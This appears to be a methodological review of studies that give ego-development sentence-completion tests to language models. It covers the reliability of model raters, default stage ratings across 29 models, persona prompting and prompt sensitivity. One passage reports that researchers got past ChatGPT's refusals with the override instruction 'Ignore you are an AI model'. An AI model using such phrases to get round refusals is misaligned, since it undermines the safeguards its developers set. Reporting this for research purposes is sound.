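Madl and Cook-Greuter's whole pipeline appears to be about as good as a certified person at giving a total rating to a full 36-stem protocol written in English by an educated adult somewhere between Self-Aware and Construct-Aware. This doesn't extend to other model raters or other scoring tasks. Even Madl and Cook-Greuter recommend the pipeline only for research and low-stakes uses, with a person reviewing any decision that matters.

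A general-purpose model with a prompt can usually tell a very early answer from a very late one, but it cannot reliably determine one person's stage or detect a small difference between two protocols. In the DSCT study, the model's rating differed from the human reference by half a stage or more for 44 of 82 people. If two respondents with one protocol each score half a stage apart, the gap could easily be due to rater error.

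Comparisons between large groups are safer if one model rates everyone with the same prompt and makes the same kind of error on both groups' texts. The first condition is easy to meet, but it rules out comparing stages across studies that used different raters, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored identical sentences so differently. The second is harder to meet because a model that is too strict with short, plain answers may be too generous with polished ones. Repeating the rating ten times, or three times as Xiao and colleagues did for the answers of the 29 models, makes a score more stable but does not remove this bias.

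The error rates above all come from answers written by people, which is the main difficulty in using model raters on text that other models wrote. A rater's bias on machine-written answers could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, and finding out would require human raters to score the same answers.

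## What stage language models receive when no persona is assigned

Three groups have published accounts of giving language models an ego-development test without telling them whom to imitate or which stage to aim for. A model's answers under those conditions are its default response. Integral Life gave the MAP to GPT-3 in December 2022. A year later, two researchers in Houston gave the WUSCT to ChatGPT and Bard, and in May 2026 Xiao and colleagues gave the DSCT to 29 models. Only the 2026 study is large enough to show a pattern. Newer models generally got higher ratings, from stage 2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to stage 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have published a default result for any model released since.

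### Two early attempts

In *The Maturing Test*, Smith announced that Integral Life, which he runs, had used GPT-3 to complete the MAP's sentence stems, including "A true friend…" and "Rules are…". The written announcement does not include the stage, the completions or the scorer's identity. Integral Life's recorded discussion with Cook-Greuter, also titled *The Maturing Test* (2022), gives the result.

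Even the model's identity is slightly uncertain. According to a guide from the Integral European Conference, ChatGPT filled out the test. The difference matters because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse as a helpful assistant, while the original GPT-3 only continued whatever text it received. Assistant training may itself raise a model's stage.

Lu and Huang (2023), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, claim the first use of the WUSCT on language models. That may be correct, since the MAP is only a revision of the test. They were studying personality rather than maturity, and they also gave the chatbots a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, a Big Five inventory and a short test of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. They added the WUSCT because people can hide socially undesirable traits on questionnaires, and they hoped sentence completion would reach a deeper layer of personality.

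ChatGPT and Bard, then Google's chatbot, each completed the WUSCT once. The test is not public, so Lu and Huang took the stems from an alcohol-treatment website. They had no psychologist to score the answers, so they asked each chatbot to assess the other's. Bard placed ChatGPT at the Autonomous stage, E8. ChatGPT wrote a character sketch of Bard under ten headings but assigned no stage, so the study contains only one stage rating.

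Lu and Huang's description of the scoring does not match Loevinger's. They write that each completion gets a score from 1 to 4, and that "ogive rules" then turn these scores into a stage from E2 to E9. The ogive rule needs a stage for every completion, and four possible scores cannot distinguish eight stages. The error probably did not affect the result, because Bard's printed assessment contains no item scores or counts. It gives the verdict first, then strengths, weaknesses and a prediction that the respondent will be "a good friend, partner, and parent".

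Lu and Huang do not publish the completions or the prompts they used for the test and the assessments, so it is unclear whether the answers were strictly default responses. ChatGPT at first declined to answer the personality questionnaires, and the researchers got past such refusals with instructions like "Ignore you are an AI model". If they did the same for the WUSCT, both chatbots were answering under a minimal persona, an unspecified human being.

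Bard had not been tested as a rater, so its E8 score shows only that it found the answers mature. It might have given E8 to any considerate, well-written text. One control could have checked this by having Bard score a protocol that trained raters had already placed at Conformist. The risk is real because the models in Bronlet's comparison differed widely on the same sentences. ChatGPT's description of Bard is no stronger evidence. It mentions traditional family roles and the need for rules to keep society in order, which are Conformist themes, but people at later stages also write about family and rules.

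### Twenty-nine models complete the DSCT

Xiao and colleagues gave each model the same instructions as their human participants. The first ten stems concern the respondent ("When a promise is broken…") and the other ten concern people in general ("A person works very hard on something important, but it fails…"). Respondents should write the first thought that comes to mind, without overthinking it, and can answer with a single word, a short phrase or a full paragraph. The researchers also gave the models an example of the file format they wanted, and each model answered all 20 stems in one pass.

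Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each completed questionnaire and assigned a Kegan stage with a short explanation. It did this three times per model. The table gives 13 of the 29 results.

| Model | Stage | What the rater cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | Single-word emotional reactions and outcomes |
| Llama 2 | 3 | A wish for harmony and for meeting everyone's needs |
| Llama 3 | 3 | Brief reactions to events and to other people |
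| Gemma 3 | 3 | Looking outside itself for what is right; deferring to the group |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3/4 | Respect and harmony, with some values of its own |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3/4 | Intuition, balanced against outside demands |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | Concise answers based on principles and purpose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | "Internal operational protocols" and defined goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | Its own sense of purpose and values |
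| GPT-5.4 | 4 | "Non-negotiable" values; having outgrown an old pattern |
| GPT-5.5 | 4/5 | Firm principles, with a changing view of its own identity |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 4/5 | Its own values, and a readiness to debug its beliefs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | Comfort with paradox; provisional statements; examining its own system of values |

Of the 29 models, 15 are at stage 4, four are above it, and ten are below. In Kegan's theory, a person at stage 4 judges outside expectations by their own value system, while a person at stage 3 depends on the approval of others. The models average 3.81, compared with 3.44 for the study's human participants when models rated them. Among the participants whose stage at least two human raters agreed on, none was at stage 5.

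The researchers also divided the models into two tiers. The 18 "frontier" models, broadly each company's most capable ones, averaged 3.97 with a standard deviation of 0.61. The 11 "compact/fast" models averaged 3.55 with a standard deviation of 0.42. To test for a trend over time, they fitted a regression of the form

stage = a + b·(release date) + c·(tier) + d·(release date × tier)

The last term allows the trend to be steeper in one tier than in the other. It was not significant, so the data do not show that the trend differs between tiers. Together the three terms account for about 70% of the variation in stage (R² = 0.698, F(3,25) = 19.22, p < 0.001). This figure combines the effects of date and tier, and Xiao and colleagues do not report the share due to date alone.

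According to the paper, a rating describes the structure of the text a model produced in response to one questionnaire. The paper does not attribute human developmental stages to language models, and it states that the labels may not capture any stable internal property of a model.

### How firm the trend is

The abstract is less cautious and reports "stable stage-like differences across model families", but the study could not have detected instability. Xiao and colleagues describe one completed questionnaire per model, and the degrees of freedom in the regression correspond to 29 data points, one for each model. Gemini rated each questionnaire three times, which measures how consistently it rates the same text but not how much a model's answers change when it takes the test again. Language models usually produce different text each time. In their experiment with simulated personas, the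 researchers generated six sets of answers per persona to address this problem.

The published results also don't include how often Gemini's three ratings agreed. The table lists only one stage per model, so a model at 4/5 might have received 4/5 three times, or 4, 4/5 and 5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo has a large influence on the regression. It was one of the first models released and has the lowest stage, a full stage below any other. Its rating contributes 36% of the total variation (the sum of the ratings' squared distances from their average). Xiao and colleagues do not report the regression without it. The trend would probably weaken but remain, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 are also early models with low stages.

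GPT-3.5 Turbo has the opposite effect on the comparison of tiers, narrowing the gap. The study does not list every model's tier, but it must have counted GPT-3.5 Turbo as a frontier model, because if the compact tier included a model at stage 2, its standard deviation would be about 0.5 rather than 0.42. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the frontier average rises from 3.97 to 4.09, and the gap between the tiers grows from 0.43 to 0.54.

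Comparing successive versions of the same product avoids some of these difficulties, because one company's models tend to have more in common. The table of results allows eight such comparisons. Four of them show a rise:

- Claude Opus, from 4 (version 4) to 5 (version 4.6)
- Gemma, from 3 (version 3) to 4 (version 4)
- Qwen Max, from 3/4 (version 2.5) to 4 (version 3)
- GPT-5, from 4 (version 5.4) to 4/5 (version 5.5)

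The other four (Grok, Llama, Gemini Flash and the small GPT "Mini" models) did not change. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four changes would be rises by chance one time in sixteen, so this is modest support for the trend. Two of the rises are only half a stage, a difference that a model rater can easily produce by mistake.

The claim that larger models get higher stages has weaker support. The tiers are a rough guide to size, and most of the companies do not publish their models' sizes. Mistral's Medium 3.1 received a higher stage (4/5) than its Large 3 (4).

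### Stage 2 for one-word answers

Gemini explained GPT-3.5 Turbo's stage by its single-word answers, such as "Disappointed", "Relieved", "Negotiate" and "Oppose". Kegan's stage 2 describes someone who sees other people mainly as helping or hindering their own plans. The word "Disappointed" does not imply such an outlook, and the instructions had said that a single word was an acceptable answer.

Gemini cited the answer "I feel disappointed" among the evidence for placing Llama 3 at stage 3. In the other questionnaire, the same reaction, expressed in a single word, counted towards stage 2. The two questionnaires no doubt differed in other ways too.

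The guide for the study's human raters included a warning about brief answers and answers that only name a feeling, and instructions to record lower confidence when they had little to go on. Gemini was asked for a stage and gave one, but its prompt had no such warning and no place to record confidence.

Other scoring systems treat thin evidence differently. *GenPT* (2026) tests language models with stories about pictures, and its prompt tells the rater to give the neutral score of 4 on the seven-point scale when a story has no evidence on some dimension, and to say so. Loevinger's rule of scoring uninterpretable answers as Conformist has a similar effect. Both rules put an uninformative answer in the middle of the scale, where most people are, whereas Gemini scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's questionnaire nearly at the bottom. Conformist is closest to Kegan's stage 3, so under a rule of that kind GPT-3.5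 Turbo might well have been scored at stage 3, like the two Llama models.

### A rater that was also a respondent

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its own questionnaire along with the others, and the ratings show no sign of favouritism. Gemini gave itself a 4, the most common stage, and rated four models from other companies higher. The six Google models average 3.75 and the other 23 average 3.83.

A subtler bias would not show up in those averages. Gemini might favour the style that recent models from all companies share, with balanced sentences and talk of values and growth. Older models use this style less, so such a preference would look exactly like a trend over time.

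Xiao and colleagues raise the related possibility that models whose own answers are at a late stage may interpret other people's answers from the perspective of that stage and rate them too high. They add that nobody has tested this directly, but the evidence they have suggests otherwise, at least for ratings of people and simulated personas. Claude Opus 4.6, whose own answers received the highest stage, never rated a persona above its intended stage, while GPT-5 Mini, whose answers were at stage 3/4, did so in 17% of cases. With real people, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average stricter than the human raters.

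It is unknown whether Gemini scores other models too generously. Research on picture-story tests offers a partial precedent for checking this. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) also used models to score a large number of stories, but first compared the candidate raters with averaged human scores on 90 stories from the scoring guidelines. Xiao and colleagues made comparable checks on people's answers and on simulated personas, but not on default responses, which are the only text the trend is based on.

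### Four explanations for the rise

Even if the trend is real, in the sense that Gemini would find it again with new questionnaires, it could have any of several causes, or a combination of them.

A more capable model can fit more considerations into a sentence and keep them consistent, which is much of what a late-stage answer requires. The difference between frontier and compact models fits this explanation, particularly since it also appears among models released after April 2025, where differences in age matter less. But the two tiers also differ in the style and perhaps the length of their answers, which could contribute to the difference. Default responses are also a poor measure of capability, because a model may be able to write at a later stage than it does without a persona. Studies of persona prompts address this question.

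Many newer models also reason in a separate stretch of text before they answer. People taking the DSCT are supposed to write their first thought, which a model that drafts and revises does not do. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether this feature was on. Running the same model with and without it would show how much it affects the results.

If newer models write more, the rater has more text in which to find signs of a late stage. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 fit this explanation, but DeepSeek R1 does not, since Gemini called its answers concise and still gave it a 4. A short answer therefore need not get a low stage if it contains a principle or a purpose. The study gives no word counts, but the researchers say they are releasing their data, so anyone with the answers could count the words.

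A better test would be to ask every model for about 15 words per stem and see whether the trend remains. The example of the file format is also worth checking. The published prompt replaces it with a placeholder, but if its sample answers were a sentence long, some models may have copied that length while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

Equalising length with a strict word limit could remove some of the difference under study, because complex thoughts often take more words. Trying two or three limits would help, since a trend that appears at both 15 and 40 words is unlikely to be due to length alone.

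After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to behave as an assistant. This post-training teaches habits of expression as well as skills. In *The Vertical Development of AI*, Alis quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the company's choice to train Claude "at the level of identity, character, values, and personality". A model trained this way will readily mention its values when asked what it does if somebody wants it to compromise.

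Kegan's stage 4 is defined by having values of one's own, and ten of Gemini's 15 explanations for a rating of 4 cite values or principles. Stage 5 involves holding one's own system loosely and tolerating contradiction, and an assistant that has learned to qualify its claims and acknowledge the other side will produce sentences that sound like this. In a stranger explanation, Gemini credited Gemini 2.5 Flash with "internal operational protocols", but the model may only have been describing itself as a computer program.

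Fluency in the theory could have the same effect. Alis, who works in adult development, asked Claude to describe its "centre of gravity", a term from her field, and Claude placed it in "Achiever/Pluralist territory", roughly E6 to E7 on Loevinger's scale. This was a conversation with no stems or scoring, and the question supplied the framework. But the answer shows how easily a current model uses the vocabulary of stages. The DSCT's stems are too new for most of the 29 models to have been trained on them, though a model could still use language it had learned from books on development.

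Some companies publish a model both before post-training (the base version) and after it, and comparing the two is the cleanest way to test whether post-training or capability explains the model's stage. Both versions have the same size and initial training. A researcher would give the base version the stems as a document to continue, limit both versions' answers to the same length and collect many questionnaires from each. Repetition matters especially for the base version because it imitates whoever might plausibly have written the document, so it could answer like a teenager on one run and a retired judge on the next. If the base versions averaged around 3 and the post-trained versions around 4, post-training would be the main cause. If both versions improved together from one generation to the next, capability would be the better explanation.

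**Rater preference.** Under the first three explanations, the difference lies in the answers. The fourth is that Gemini scores newer models higher because of their writing style. Human raters could test this by scoring the same questionnaires without knowing the model or year each came from, ideally with some human questionnaires mixed in. This would not take long, since there are only 29 questionnaires here and two raters scored 46 simulated ones for the experiment with personas.

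The test with human raters should also come first, because if they found no trend, there would be none for capability, length or style to explain. A second model from another company would be a cheaper but weaker substitute for human raters, because it may share the first model's biases.

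## How far prompting moves the measured stage

A default response is what a model writes when the prompt doesn't specify a persona. With a different prompt, the same model may score at a much higher or lower stage. People can also shift the stage they score at, within limits that psychologists measured long before anyone gave the test to a language model.

### How far people can move

Psychologists first studied this question as a problem of faking. They expected that people could lower their stage but not raise it, and five experiments partly confirmed this. People who tried to make a bad impression or to score low usually fell below Conformist. People who tried to score high either stayed where they were or gained about half a step. That is probably one stage on the current scale, because Self-Aware was then numbered as a half step between Conformist and Conscientious. Only intensive study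 of ego development seemed to produce a genuine increase in scores.

Trying to make a good impression unexpectedly lowered the scores of people who had scored high, especially women. A likely reason is that conventional answers make a good impression and tend to score as Conformist.

Later studies asked people to do their best. Jurich and Holt tried modified instructions in 1987, and Blumentritt, Novy and colleagues (1996) repeated that study with some changes in *Effects of maximum performance instructions on the sentence completion test*. Ninety adults took the WUSCT with the standard instructions. A week later they took it again, randomly assigned to follow the standard instructions, play a role, or make their best effort. Role-play and best effort each raised scores by about half a level. The effect size, a standardised measure of the change, was .23 with item sums and .45 with total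 protocol ratings. The gap may come from the scoring, since a few better answers add little to a sum but can move a protocol past a cutoff.

Two experiments with 127 and 128 young people aged 9 to 15 tested whether special instructions raise scores on a children's version of the test, and whether they make it less reliable. On a retest, some were asked to make a favourable impression on the tester, and others to answer in as adult and mature a way as they could. Only the request for maturity raised scores significantly, and neither instruction changed the test's reliability.

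The researchers' explanation is that respondents can learn something about what the test measures from the instruction "be mature" but not from "make a good impression." The researchers distinguish a person's functional (usual) level, which the test shows under standard instructions, from an optimal (best) level, which the person reaches when they know what to aim for. According to Blumentritt and colleagues, the two are about half a level apart in adults.

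Small changes in the wording of instructions seem to affect people's answers less. Crist (1974) gave the same sentence stems to three groups of 20. One set of instructions stressed real feelings, another asked for an immediate response, and the third was neutral. The answers did not differ significantly between groups. However, Crist was not measuring ego development, and groups of 20 are too small to reveal anything but a large effect.

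### One model writes as 23 people

Nobody appears to have given a language model the best-effort instruction, so the main evidence comes from a much stronger kind of prompt. Xiao and colleagues took 23 profiles of people from books and articles on adult development and had Gemini 3.1 Pro complete the DSCT as each of them. Each profile combines a target stage with a short account of how someone at that stage makes sense of things. The profiles include "Walter the Teacher" at Kegan's stage 3, Peter, a husband and employee, at 3/4, and Helen, an executive in transition, at 4/5. Gemini completed the test six times per profile, which gave 138 protocols.

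The persona prompt instructed Gemini to adopt the person's "developmental model, worldview, iq, and tone of voice completely". A second instruction was to give short answers that reflected the person's specific developmental stage, in mostly plain language.

Sixteen of the 23 profiles are in the middle of the scale, at stage 3, 3/4 or 4. Only one is at stage 2, one at 2/3, three at 4/5 and two at stage 5, so the evidence about the extremes comes from very few profiles. Two of the profiles at 3/4 are called "Manager B" and come from the same book, so they may describe the same person.

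Twelve models then rated the protocols without seeing the profiles. Two people with a basic orientation to Kegan's theory independently rated 46 of the protocols, two from each profile. The table shows how often selected raters assigned exactly the intended stage.

| Rater | All protocols | Full stages (2, 3, 4, 5) | Half-stages (2/3, 3/4, 4/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
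| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 96.4% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 100% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.3% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Two people (46 protocols) | 65.2% | 91.3% | 39.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.6% | 73.6% | 21.2% |

(The human percentages imply 23 protocols of each kind, whereas the list of profiles gives 24 at full stages and 22 at half-stages.)

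The human ratings are the most convincing part of the experiment. All 46 were within half a stage of the target. A rater who always wrote "3/4" would have been within half a stage on 70% of them and exactly right on 30%. The persona prompts therefore changed the text roughly as intended, and people could see the change without knowing the target.

When the human rating missed the target, it was half a stage too high for 13 protocols and half a stage too low for three, even though the researchers used the lower rating whenever the two people disagreed. Eight of the nine models that made errors also rated too high more often than too low. This suggests that Gemini wrote slightly above the target stage. Its default response had received a 4, and 13 of the 23 profiles are below 4, so drifting back towards its usual style would produce this pattern. Breaking down the human ratings by target stage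 could test this explanation, but the paper does not do so.

### Why three raters made no mistakes

The three models' perfect scores are weaker evidence of their skill than they seem. Only two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated the real participants, and their ratings matched the human ratings exactly in just 46% of cases. On the simulated half-stages, all three models were right every time, while people were right less than half the time.

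One explanation is that Gemini and the model raters learned the theory from the same literature, so the raters recognised the textbook description that Gemini had turned into 20 answers. Some of the descriptions come from well-known cases in Kegan's writing, which the models may have read. A person with a short rating guide would miss many of the textbook cues in the answers. A protocol can therefore contain enough information for a model to identify its target stage without closely resembling what a person at that stage would write.

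The procedure may also have made the task easier. According to the paper, the simulation prompt discouraged wording that would give the stage away, but the printed instructions include only a request for plain language. The raters' prompt mentions "several candidates", so a model may have read many protocols together and assigned stages by comparing them, which is easier than judging one alone.

Human raters saw protocols labeled with random IDs, but the paper does not state which IDs the models were given. The IDs in its list of profiles contain the stage, as in "S34.1" for someone at 3/4. If the models received these IDs with the answers, they could have read the stage from the label. GPT-5 Mini's many errors on half-stages make this unlikely, though a weaker model might have overlooked the label. Using random IDs for every rater would rule this out in a replication.

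### The same personas with Loevinger's stems

Xiao and colleagues repeated the simulation with the 36 stems of Loevinger's test, using the same profiles and instructions. Gemini again wrote six protocols for each profile. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the intended stage for all 23 profiles in all six rounds, as they had with the DSCT.

Gemini's ability to write at different stages therefore does not depend on the 20 new stems. The comparison cannot show which set of stems works better, because neither rater made an error on either set. Only models rated these protocols, and they used Kegan's stages without Loevinger's scoring manual, so the result does not show that a model can produce a protocol that a trained rater would place at, for example, E8.

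Some of the source descriptions make finer distinctions than the ratings do. Developmental researchers sometimes write 4(3) for a person who is mostly at stage 4 with some of stage 3 remaining, and 3(4) for a person who is mostly at stage 3 with some of stage 4 emerging. The raters had to rate both as 3/4, so it is unknown whether Gemini's answers preserved the difference.

### What a persona prompt shows

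One model produced text at nearly every stage from 2 to 5 when prompted to do so. Prompting does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so this model's default rating of 4 is only one point in the range it can produce with the same weights.

The model's downward shift resembles what people can do, since they also fell below Conformist when they faked low. The model appears to have moved further upward than people did. Its shift from Kegan's stage 4 to stage 5 equals about two stages on Loevinger's scale, while people who tried to score high gained half a step at most.

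This comparison is unfair, however, because Gemini was given a description of what better looked like, while the people were only told to do better. Gemini's training data probably also included a good deal about adult development, and study was the one thing that seemed to produce real gains in people's scores. To compare the two properly, researchers would give people the same 23 profiles and ask them to complete the test as the person in each one. If people could also write convincing stage-5 answers from a description, the difference between people and models would be much smaller than it now looks. It would still be unclear whether a stage that changes on request belongs to the model at all.

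The experiment also cannot show how sensitive a model is to small changes in a prompt. The profiles describe the target stage's way of thinking, so when Gemini's answers changed, it was following the most important part of its instructions. A model could do this perfectly whether it gave the same default response to ten different wordings of "Please complete the following sentences" or ten different responses.

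A single profile may also describe someone's job, marriage and way of handling conflict, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of each. A profile with only a job and an age would show how much of the shift comes from social stereotypes. For example, a model might write at a later stage for an executive coach than for a soldier, even when the profiles don't describe how either of them thinks.

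Only one model wrote the protocols, so the range may be wider or narrower for other models. An older model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose default answers were single words, might not reach stage 5 even with a full description.

### Simulated people are too consistent

The human raters noticed that the simulated answers were unusually consistent. Xiao and colleagues followed up by having Gemini 3.1 Pro assign a stage to each answer separately. When Gemini had written as a person at stage 4, nearly all 20 answers received a 4. Real participants' answers varied much more from stem to stem. On three stems, including "When what used to work no longer works…", some people at stage 3 gave answers that looked like stage 4.

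The researchers don't quantify this difference, for example by reporting the average spread of stages within a protocol. Gemini was also rating its own writing. If it rated all 20 answers together, its impression of one could have influenced its ratings of the others. But that would have made the real participants look more uniform too, so it probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

The persona prompt may well explain why the answers were so uniform, since it told Gemini to reflect one specific stage and Gemini produced all the answers in one go. Real people's answers normally spread over several stages, so a rater might suspect a simulated protocol among real ones from its uniformity alone. Uniform answers are also a problem for the ogive rule, which assumes a normal spread.

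Raters did so well partly because the answers were uniform. If every answer points to the same stage, a rater can misread several and still reach the right total. The two human raters agreed on the simulated protocols with a weighted kappa of 0.927, compared with 0.49 to 0.81 for pairs of raters on real people. Part of this gap arises because the simulated people covered a wider range of stages, which raises kappa. By a rough calculation, the same disagreements would have given a kappa of about 0.87 if the simulated people's stages had been as close together as the real people's, so the wider range explains only part of the gap.

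A real person at a half-stage, such as between stages 3 and 4, would presumably give some answers typical of each stage. A simulated person might do the same, or might write 20 answers that are all halfway between. The paper only gives an example for stage 4. Publishing the separate ratings for the 11 half-stage profiles would show whether a model can imitate a person in transition or only a blend of two descriptions.

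### Role-play on personality questionnaires

Lu and Huang also used role-play prompts, but they report them only for the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types. They gave ChatGPT and Bard a description of a type and had them choose A or B for each item as a person of that type would. The answers "closely aligned" with the requested type, although the researchers give no percentage. They report no role-play results for the WUSCT, so the study contains no evidence on whether role-play changes the measured ego-development stage.

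Results on a questionnaire do not carry over easily to sentence completion, because a model can answer some questionnaire items by matching words. For example, one type is described as impulsive, and the first item is whether one would plan a day out or "just go". To complete "When I am criticized…" as a Conformist, however, the model has to work out what a Conformist would find important about criticism.

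In Lu and Huang's tests without role-play, two users gave the same questionnaire to the same chatbots and got different types. Bard came out as ENFJ for one user and INTJ for the other, a difference of two letters out of four, and ChatGPT came out as ISTJ for one and INTJ for the other. A single WUSCT protocol from each chatbot isn't enough to tell whether its stage would also have changed between users.

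The answers also varied with the model that gave them. Lu and Huang trained several statistical classifiers to tell whether a set of Myers-Briggs answers came from ChatGPT or Bard, and the best were right 88% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the reported percentages are consistent with a test on only 26 sets of answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, likewise found that the traits models showed in role-play depended significantly on the model's parameters. A model may therefore keep some of its usual style when given a persona, which would fit the upward drift in Gemini's simulated protocols.

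### Sentence completion under pressure to look good

*GenPT* comes closer to testing ordinary prompt changes, because it keeps the persona the same and changes the situation in which the persona answers. Its sentence-completion part has 97 new stems on relationships, personal growth, outlook on life and social pressures, and each session uses 20 of them. The researchers wrote new material because they expected models to recognize the classic tests. When they showed Gemini a picture from a well-known picture-story test, it named the test and the card.

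A model rates each completion from 0 (very well adjusted) to 6 (severely conflicted), with 3 for a neutral or conventional answer, then averages the scores for areas such as family, career and self-attitudes. This scoring has little in common with Loevinger's, because it measures distress, whereas ego development concerns the complexity of a person's thinking. For example, one person might complete "I feel that my father is always…" with "there for me" and another with "torn between protecting me and letting me go, as I am with my own son". The second of these invented answers contains more conflict and would probably score worse on adjustment, but it might well earn a later ego stage.

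A second step combines the sentence scores with scores from picture stories and inkblots, and a model uses all three to estimate personality traits, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers do not report stability for sentence completion alone, so none of the figures below is specific to it.

The personality estimates used 15 anime characters, and the mental-health estimates used 15 simulated counselling clients. Each persona answered under neutral instructions, then in a job interview where it was meant to show its best self, and then in a confidential counselling room where it was meant to answer honestly. The table shows the weighted kappa between the neutral and job-interview results, for ordinary questionnaires and for three small models that interpreted the projective answers.

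| Estimate | Questionnaire | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Intern-S1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Myers-Briggs type | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Depression | 0.77 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.67 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.42 |

The questionnaires were more stable in every row, but the researchers still see an advantage for projective tests. They interpret the direction of the changes as a sign that pressure to look good distorts questionnaires but not projective tests. On suicidal thoughts, 71% of the questionnaire's changes in the job interview and 88% in the counselling room were towards a healthier result. With Qwen3-8B as interpreter, the projective results changed in both directions about equally often.

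A less favourable reading is that the projective mental-health results were mostly noise. A kappa near zero means that a persona's rating in the job interview had almost no relation to its rating under neutral instructions, and random changes would also have no preferred direction. Under the researchers' own scheme, low agreement without a clear direction counts as noise. They attribute the low kappas to having only one rating per persona, but a small sample should produce some high values by chance too. None of the projective tests' 12 kappas for depression and suicidal thoughts across both situations is above 0.05.

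The test of context has a similar difficulty, because its result depends on which model is the interpreter. Before the assessment, the simulated clients had a long conversation with a sympathetic psychologist, which should lower their depression. With Qwen3-8B as interpreter, depression ratings shifted by an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 3, ten times the questionnaire's 0.08. The shift was 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini and zero with Phi-4-mini. The abstract of the July 2026 version, also titled *GenPT*, gives the tenfold difference without mentioning this dependence.

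The three models interpreted the same answers, so the spread in the measured effect of counselling, from nothing to 0.80, came from differences between the models and not from the personas' writing. Qwen3-8B was not clearly the most accurate of the three. In a separate check against known labels, it identified the depression level of 3 of 15 personas, while the other two identified 6 each. Guessing among the four levels would get about 4 right.

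Two lessons also apply to ego development. A study of how a prompt changes a model's stage needs more than one rater, because one rater's scores may show a large shift where another's show none. It also needs a second run under the original prompt, which would show how much results change when nothing else does. The *GenPT* experiments do not include this second run.

### A test of prompt sensitivity

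Wang and colleagues compared how models and people scored on personality questionnaires when the test was repeated and when items were reworded. They found that the models' scores varied more from one run to the next and depended heavily on wording. Nobody appears to have published the same checks for models' default responses to ego-development stems, though they would not be difficult to run.

The first step is to find out how much one model's stage varies under one prompt. The number of protocols needed for each condition depends on that variation. With σ as the standard deviation of the stage over repeated runs and δ as the smallest difference worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about

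n = 16·(σ/δ)²

protocols per condition. If σ is half a stage, 16 protocols are enough to detect a shift of half a stage, but a quarter of a stage requires 64. Twenty per condition would be a reasonable start. A suitable set of conditions would be:

- the published DSCT prompt, unchanged;
- nine rewordings of its instructions with the same meaning;
- a limit of 15 words per answer, and a limit of 40;
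- three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the test), which set up a job interview, set up a confidential conversation, or ask for answers as mature as possible;
- three arrangements of the stems: reversed, shuffled, and each in a separate conversation.

This makes 18 conditions and 360 protocols per model. The job interview and the request for maturity correspond to the two instructions in the experiments with young people. If models behaved like the young people, only the request for maturity would raise the measured stage. The separate conversations prevent a model from seeing its earlier answers. If this made its protocols less uniform, some of their usual consistency would come from the model imitating itself.

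A model from a different company should score each protocol separately, under a random ID. A second model and two people should score a sample from every condition. The human ratings matter most in the conditions with word limits, since a model rater may treat length as a sign of a later stage.

The results would show how far to trust the published default ratings. Many of the differences between models in those ratings are only half a stage. If a neutral rewording of the prompt moved a model by that much, the order of the models would depend on the researchers' choice of wording.

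Researchers have run only some of these checks, and mostly on personas, people or questionnaires:

| Change | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | Six runs per persona, always the same stage from the two best raters; not run for default responses | Control group in Blumentritt and colleagues |
| Reworded instructions | Not run on sentence stems; Wang and colleagues reworded questionnaire items | No significant effect in Crist |
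| Word limit | Not run | Not run in these studies |
| Pressure to look good | *GenPT*, for adjustment and with other tests mixed in | No rise; high scorers sometimes fell |
| Request for best or mature answers | Not run | About half a level in adults |
| Description of a person at a given stage | Stages 2 to 5 in Xiao and colleagues | Not run with these profiles |
| Different stems | DSCT and Loevinger's stems, personas only | Loevinger revised her stems several times |
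| Different stem order | Not run | Not run in these studies |

The cheapest missing piece is the first: 20 default protocols from one current model under the published prompt.

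## Whether the scoring manual applies to text written by a model

The scoring manuals for Loevinger's test are based entirely on people's answers. A rater could still use one to score a model's text, because the procedure doesn't require knowing who the writer is. But the manual works for people partly because of what test-takers have in common. Almost all of them have had a mother, most have had a job, and very few have read the manual. Their answers spread over several stages, and those who think in more complex ways tend to write more. A language model may differ from them in all of these ways.

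### Answers that no person would give

Suppose a model completes "My mother and I…" with "As an AI, I have no mother." Loevinger and Wessler's five scoring rules, which Zavarella reproduces, are meant to cover every possible answer, but they don't lead to a clear stage for this one. The rules for blanks and compound answers don't apply, because the sentence is meaningful and contains only one idea. The nearest human answers might come from people who never knew their mothers, but those people are writing about something missing from their lives. The rater therefore has no category to use under the rule for meaningful answers and has to return to the general theory.

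The theory could justify scoring this answer at several stages. One rater might choose E4 because the answer is no more informative than a blank. Another might choose E5 because people at that stage notice exceptions, and the answer describes the model as one. A third might read the answer as a challenge to the question's assumptions and score it near the top of the scale. These are guesses at how raters would reason, since nobody appears to have published a human score for an answer like this.

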